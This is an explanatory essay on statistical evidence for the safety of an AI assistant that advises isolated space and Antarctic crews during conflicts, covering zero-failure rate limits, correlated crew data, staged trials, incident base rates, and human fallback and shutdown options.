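The three HERA campaigns that Bell and colleagues studied had 13 missions of 45 days, or 585 crew-days. If an assistant had been on board throughout and never failed, the upper limit on its failure rate would be 3/585, or one failure in 195 crew-days. The true rate could be far lower, even zero. But an assistant that failed on average once every 195 crew-days would have a one in 20 chance of completing all 13 missions without a failure.

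| Missions without a failure | Crew-days | Upper limit on the rate |
|---|---|---|
| 13 of 45 days (three HERA campaigns) | 585 | 1 in 195 |
| 3 of 378 days (the planned CHAPEA series) | 1,134 | 1 in 378 |
| 67 of 45 days | 3,015 | 1 in 1,005 |
| 8 of 378 days | 3,024 | 1 in 1,008 |

At four missions a year, 67 HERA missions would take almost 17 years, and the developer would have to keep the same version of the assistant throughout. A single failure would raise the requirement from 3,000 crew-days to about 4,700.

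Even one failure in 1,000 crew-days is a lenient standard for Mars. NASA's 2025 evidence report on behavioural health gives 730 to 1,224 days for a mission to the planet's surface. At that failure rate, a crew away for 1,000 days would have a 63% chance of at least one dangerous mistake. Reducing the chance to 1% would require a rate of about one failure in 100,000 crew-days. To demonstrate that rate, the developer would need 300,000 crew-days without a failure, which would take a single crew more than 800 years.

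### When the rate changes during a mission

The formula treats day 5 and day 300 as equally risky. In *The role of circadian phase in sleep and performance*, a study of Antarctic winter crews, 29.6% of people reported at least moderate relationship conflict in the first month and 73.0% in the sixth. An assistant would probably face more quarrels, and harder ones, later in the winter. Sixty-seven HERA missions would provide 3,000 crew-days, but none after day 45. Eight missions of 378 days would therefore be much better evidence for a Mars crew, although the formula gives almost the same limit for both. NASA says it is unknown whether the strain of spaceflight grows steadily, accelerates or levels off.

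A developer who doubts that the failure rate is constant can count missions instead of days. If 13 missions of 45 days pass without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the share of such missions with a failure is about 21%. This limit holds however failures are spread over the 45 days, but it does not cover anything after day 45. For eight missions of 378 days without a failure, the corresponding limit is 31%.

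Both calculations also assume that somebody notices every failure. If the crew and researchers detect only a share d of failures, the limit becomes 3 ÷ (d × T). If half the failures go unnoticed, the 585 clean crew-days would show only that the rate is below about one failure in 98 crew-days.

### Crewmates are not independent cases

The three HERA campaigns involved 52 people, but they did not provide 52 separate tests. Crewmates share a commander, a broken water recycler and often the same quarrel. If the assistant wrongly supports the engineer against the doctor, the other two have to live with the result, and one mistake may affect all four people's questionnaires. Statisticians correct for this with the design effect:

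Design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × r

Here m is the number of people in a crew, and r measures how alike crewmates' results are. r is 0 if their results are no more alike than those of people from different crews, and 1 if their results are identical. With crews of four and an illustrative r of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 3 × 0.3 = 1.9. Dividing 52 by 1.9 gives about 27 effective cases. If r were 1, there would be only 13, one for each crew.

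The real value of r for an assistant's failures is unknown. Bell and colleagues report a similar-looking figure of 0.37 for ratings of social support, but it measures how alike one person's answers were at different times, not how alike crewmates' answers were. Repeated answers can also exaggerate the amount of evidence. In this study, 1,165 ratings came from only 64 people.

Several small crews provide more evidence than one large crew with the same total number of people. At the same r of 0.3, a single winter crew of 12 counts as about 2.8 independent cases, while three crews of four count as 6.3. Counting crew-days avoids treating crewmates as separate cases, but successive days are not fully independent either, because a grudge will probably last from one day to the next.

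### Splitting the risk in two

Most crew-days reveal little about how an assistant handles a severe conflict, because none is happening. A developer can make better use of limited evidence by splitting the risk:

Unsafe responses per crew-day = c × u

Here c is the number of severe conflicts per crew-day, and u is the chance that the assistant responds unsafely to one. Researchers can estimate u from staged trials, where they can arrange as many conflicts as time and volunteers allow. Because they decide how many conflicts occur in those trials, they need field records to estimate c.

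If the assistant responds safely in all 60 staged trials, the upper limit on u is 3/60, or 5%. Lowering that limit to 1% would take 300 trials with no unsafe responses. Suppose a severe conflict occurs once in 500 crew-days. If u is 5%, the assistant would respond unsafely about once in 10,000 crew-days, a chance of about 10% over a 1,000-day mission. Without staged trials, the developer would need 30,000 crew-days with no unsafe responses to show that the rate is no higher than this.

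The saving depends on the staged quarrels being as difficult for the assistant as real ones. If real quarrels were twice as likely to produce an unsafe response, the risk would double, no matter how many staged trials had gone well. The calculation also leaves out harm that begins outside a severe conflict. An assistant could start a quarrel by repeating the engineer's private complaint to the doctor, so a value of c taken from crews without an assistant might be too low.

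Multiplying two upper limits has the opposite problem. If c came from 585 crew-days without a severe conflict, its upper limit would be one in 195, and multiplying by 5% would give one unsafe response in 3,900 crew-days. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining such limits makes the estimate increasingly pessimistic. If the developer treats all possible rates as equally likely beforehand, the 95% limit for the product is about one in 8,800 crew-days.

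*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) argues that overly cautious risk estimates can backfire when people use them to make decisions. It recommends that estimates include everything already known about the risk. For a crew assistant, however, much of that knowledge would come from simulations, so including it could reintroduce the doubts that the field trial should settle.

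### How often serious incidents occur

No published rate measures severe conflict in the sense needed for c, and the nearest substitutes count very different things. The first, second and last rows below come from NASA's evidence report. The third comes from *Markers of Distress Among Behavioral and Physical Health Evacuees*, in which Kim, Cifre and colleagues followed 88 people at the American station McMurdo. The last column converts each figure to a crew of four, assuming each person has the same risk.

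| What researchers counted | Recorded frequency | For a crew of four |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural signs and symptoms on the Space Shuttle | 34 in 4,443 person-days | 1 in 33 crew-days |
| Behavioural signs and symptoms on the ISS | 9, or 0.62 per person-year | 1 in 147 crew-days |
| Psychiatric evacuations from McMurdo | 2 among 88 people in nine months | About 1 in 3,000 crew-days |
| Behavioural emergencies among US astronauts | None in about 120 person-years | Below 1 in 3,650 crew-days (95% limit) |

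The answer depends heavily on the definition. If u is 5% and severe conflicts are as common as behavioural signs on the ISS, a crew has a 29% chance of at least one unsafe response in 1,000 days. If severe conflicts are as rare as the McMurdo evacuations, the chance is less than 2%.

The McMurdo figure is very uncertain because it depends on two people. Both left for psychiatric reasons, but the researchers received no further details, so it is unclear whether conflict contributed. The figure also depends on evacuation being possible at McMurdo in winter. A station that no aircraft can reach would record no winter evacuations, however badly its crew was doing.

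Questionnaires give much higher rates. Fukunishi, Ono and colleagues (2024), in *Investigation of risk factors associated with the development of depressive symptoms*, studied 68 members of Japanese winter crews who had scored below the threshold for depression before they left. At some point during their stay, 25 reached the threshold for at least mild depression, and eight of these reached the threshold for major depression. The same paper cites an earlier finding that 5.2% of Antarctic personnel had a diagnosable psychiatric disorder. Depression and conflict can occur together, but people can also be depressed without quarrelling with anyone.

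By 2016, American astronauts had spent 120 person-years in space without an emergency. At the 95% limit, that record still allows a chance of about 24% that a crew of four would have one during a 1,000-day mission. The limit is now somewhat lower because astronauts have spent more time in space since then.

The record also depends on who counts as an astronaut. In 1985 Taylor Wang flew on the Shuttle as a payload specialist, a scientist who travelled with a particular experiment. When it failed and mission control refused him time to repair it, he threatened not to return to Earth. His crewmates offered to take on some of his work, so mission control could give him the time. NASA lists his case under behavioural emergencies reported by payload specialists, but also states that no US flight has had an emergency that required significant intervention.

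Official records probably miss many incidents. The National Academies' *Safe Passage* (2001) reports that people qualified to fly have traditionally been reluctant to talk about behavioural problems. In a survey of military pilots reported by Air & Space Forces Magazine, 33.7% had flown with a new symptom that they thought a doctor should probably evaluate. NASA notes that payload specialists reported more psychological difficulties than astronauts did. Payload specialists were selected less rigorously, but they also rarely flew twice, so they had less to lose by being honest. If records include only a third of severe conflicts, c and the estimated risk are both three times as high as they appear.

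### When the evidence will not be enough

A developer who cannot collect 3,000 crew-days can make a narrower claim, such as "In 13 missions of 45 days with healthy volunteers, experts found no dangerous advice from version 3, so the failure rate could be as high as one in 195 crew-days." A station manager could use this claim, but not as evidence of how the system performs in the sixth month of a winter.

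Pooling data would help more than extending any single programme. *Cross-cultural differences in psychosocial adaptation to isolated and confined environments* covers 13 winter crews from the United States, Poland, Russia, China and India, who were given the same questionnaires from March to October. That amounts to almost 3,200 crew-days. If every crew had used the same assistant without a failure, the upper limit on its failure rate would have been below one in 1,000 crew-days.

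The pooled limit could hide a weakness in one group, since an assistant might do well with four nationalities and misunderstand the fifth. India contributed a single crew and about 245 crew-days, which on their own support a limit of only one in 82. The agencies would also have to agree on what counts as a failure. Bell and colleagues were able to combine American and Russian simulations because both used a standard set of measures, and *Increasing fidelity in lunar and martian analogs* recommends wider use of standard protocols. A shared definition of dangerous advice would be a useful addition to those protocols.

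Another option is to let the assistant advise but not act. It could suggest that the engineer and the doctor talk after dinner, but it could not lock a door, change the water ration, release drugs or report a crew member to mission control. Engineers can check these limits by inspecting the system's connections and permissions, which takes no crew-days. But the assistant could do nothing if everyone were unconscious.

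Shuttle commanders once took a similar precaution with people. According to NASA, Brewster Shaw put a padlock on the hatch during a 1985 flight because he did not know the payload specialist Rodolfo Neri Vela well, and anyone could have opened the hatch by turning a handle. Shaw had no evidence that Neri Vela was dangerous, and later called him a "great guy". The lock made such evidence less important because it prevented the worst thing he could have done, which was to open the hatch. The lock may also have caused tension, though NASA says it does not know whether such precautions did.

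An assistant without authority can still give harmful advice. In the cockpit study, both pilots who followed the chatbot's advice on wing flaps crashed, although the chatbot could not operate the controls. A person can reject bad advice only if they have the knowledge and time to recognise it.

The crew therefore also needs a human fallback. NASA's *Risk of Behavioral Changes and Psychiatric Disorders* says that astronauts on the space station can routinely contact medical professionals on Earth. Near Mars, the radio delay would make their help too slow in a violent quarrel, so the first person to step in has to be on board. That person cannot always be the doctor, who is one of the two people in the quarrel over water. The crew would need at least two people trained to handle disputes, and any of them should be able to switch the assistant off. If they often step in early, the record will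 show only how safe the assistant is with human supervision.

### When the alternative is no timely help

Insisting on proof of a very low failure rate could leave a crew worse off. *Psychological Hibernation in Antarctica* points out that evacuation may be impossible in winter and that outside experts may be unavailable when a station needs them. A fair evaluation would therefore compare an imperfect assistant with what the crew would do without it.

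Suppose 30% of severe conflicts end with someone hurt or denied water when the crew gets no outside help, and sound advice would reduce this to 20%. Suppose also that every unsafe response leads to such an outcome. If the assistant responds unsafely 5% of the time, the share that ends badly is

0.95 × 20% + 0.05 × 100% = 24%

After 60 clean trials, the upper limit on the rate of unsafe responses is 5%. The crew would still be better off with the assistant at that rate, as it would be at any rate below 12.5%. But if sound advice reduced bad outcomes only from 30% to 28%, the assistant would have to respond unsafely less than 2.8% of the time for the crew to benefit, and the developer would need about 108 clean trials to show that.

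How much safety evidence is needed therefore depends on how much the assistant helps, which no published trial has measured for a crew in conflict. Researchers could estimate this benefit by comparing crews that receive the assistant's advice with a baseline from similar crews where it runs silently and its advice is not shown.

It may also be wrong to compare the assistant with no help at all, because crew members can talk to one another, follow a written guide or wait for an answer from Earth. If the engineer and the doctor have avoided each other for three weeks, waiting 44 minutes for a psychologist's reply would do almost no harm. The case for the assistant is much stronger if one of them is threatening the other now and nobody else on board knows what to do.
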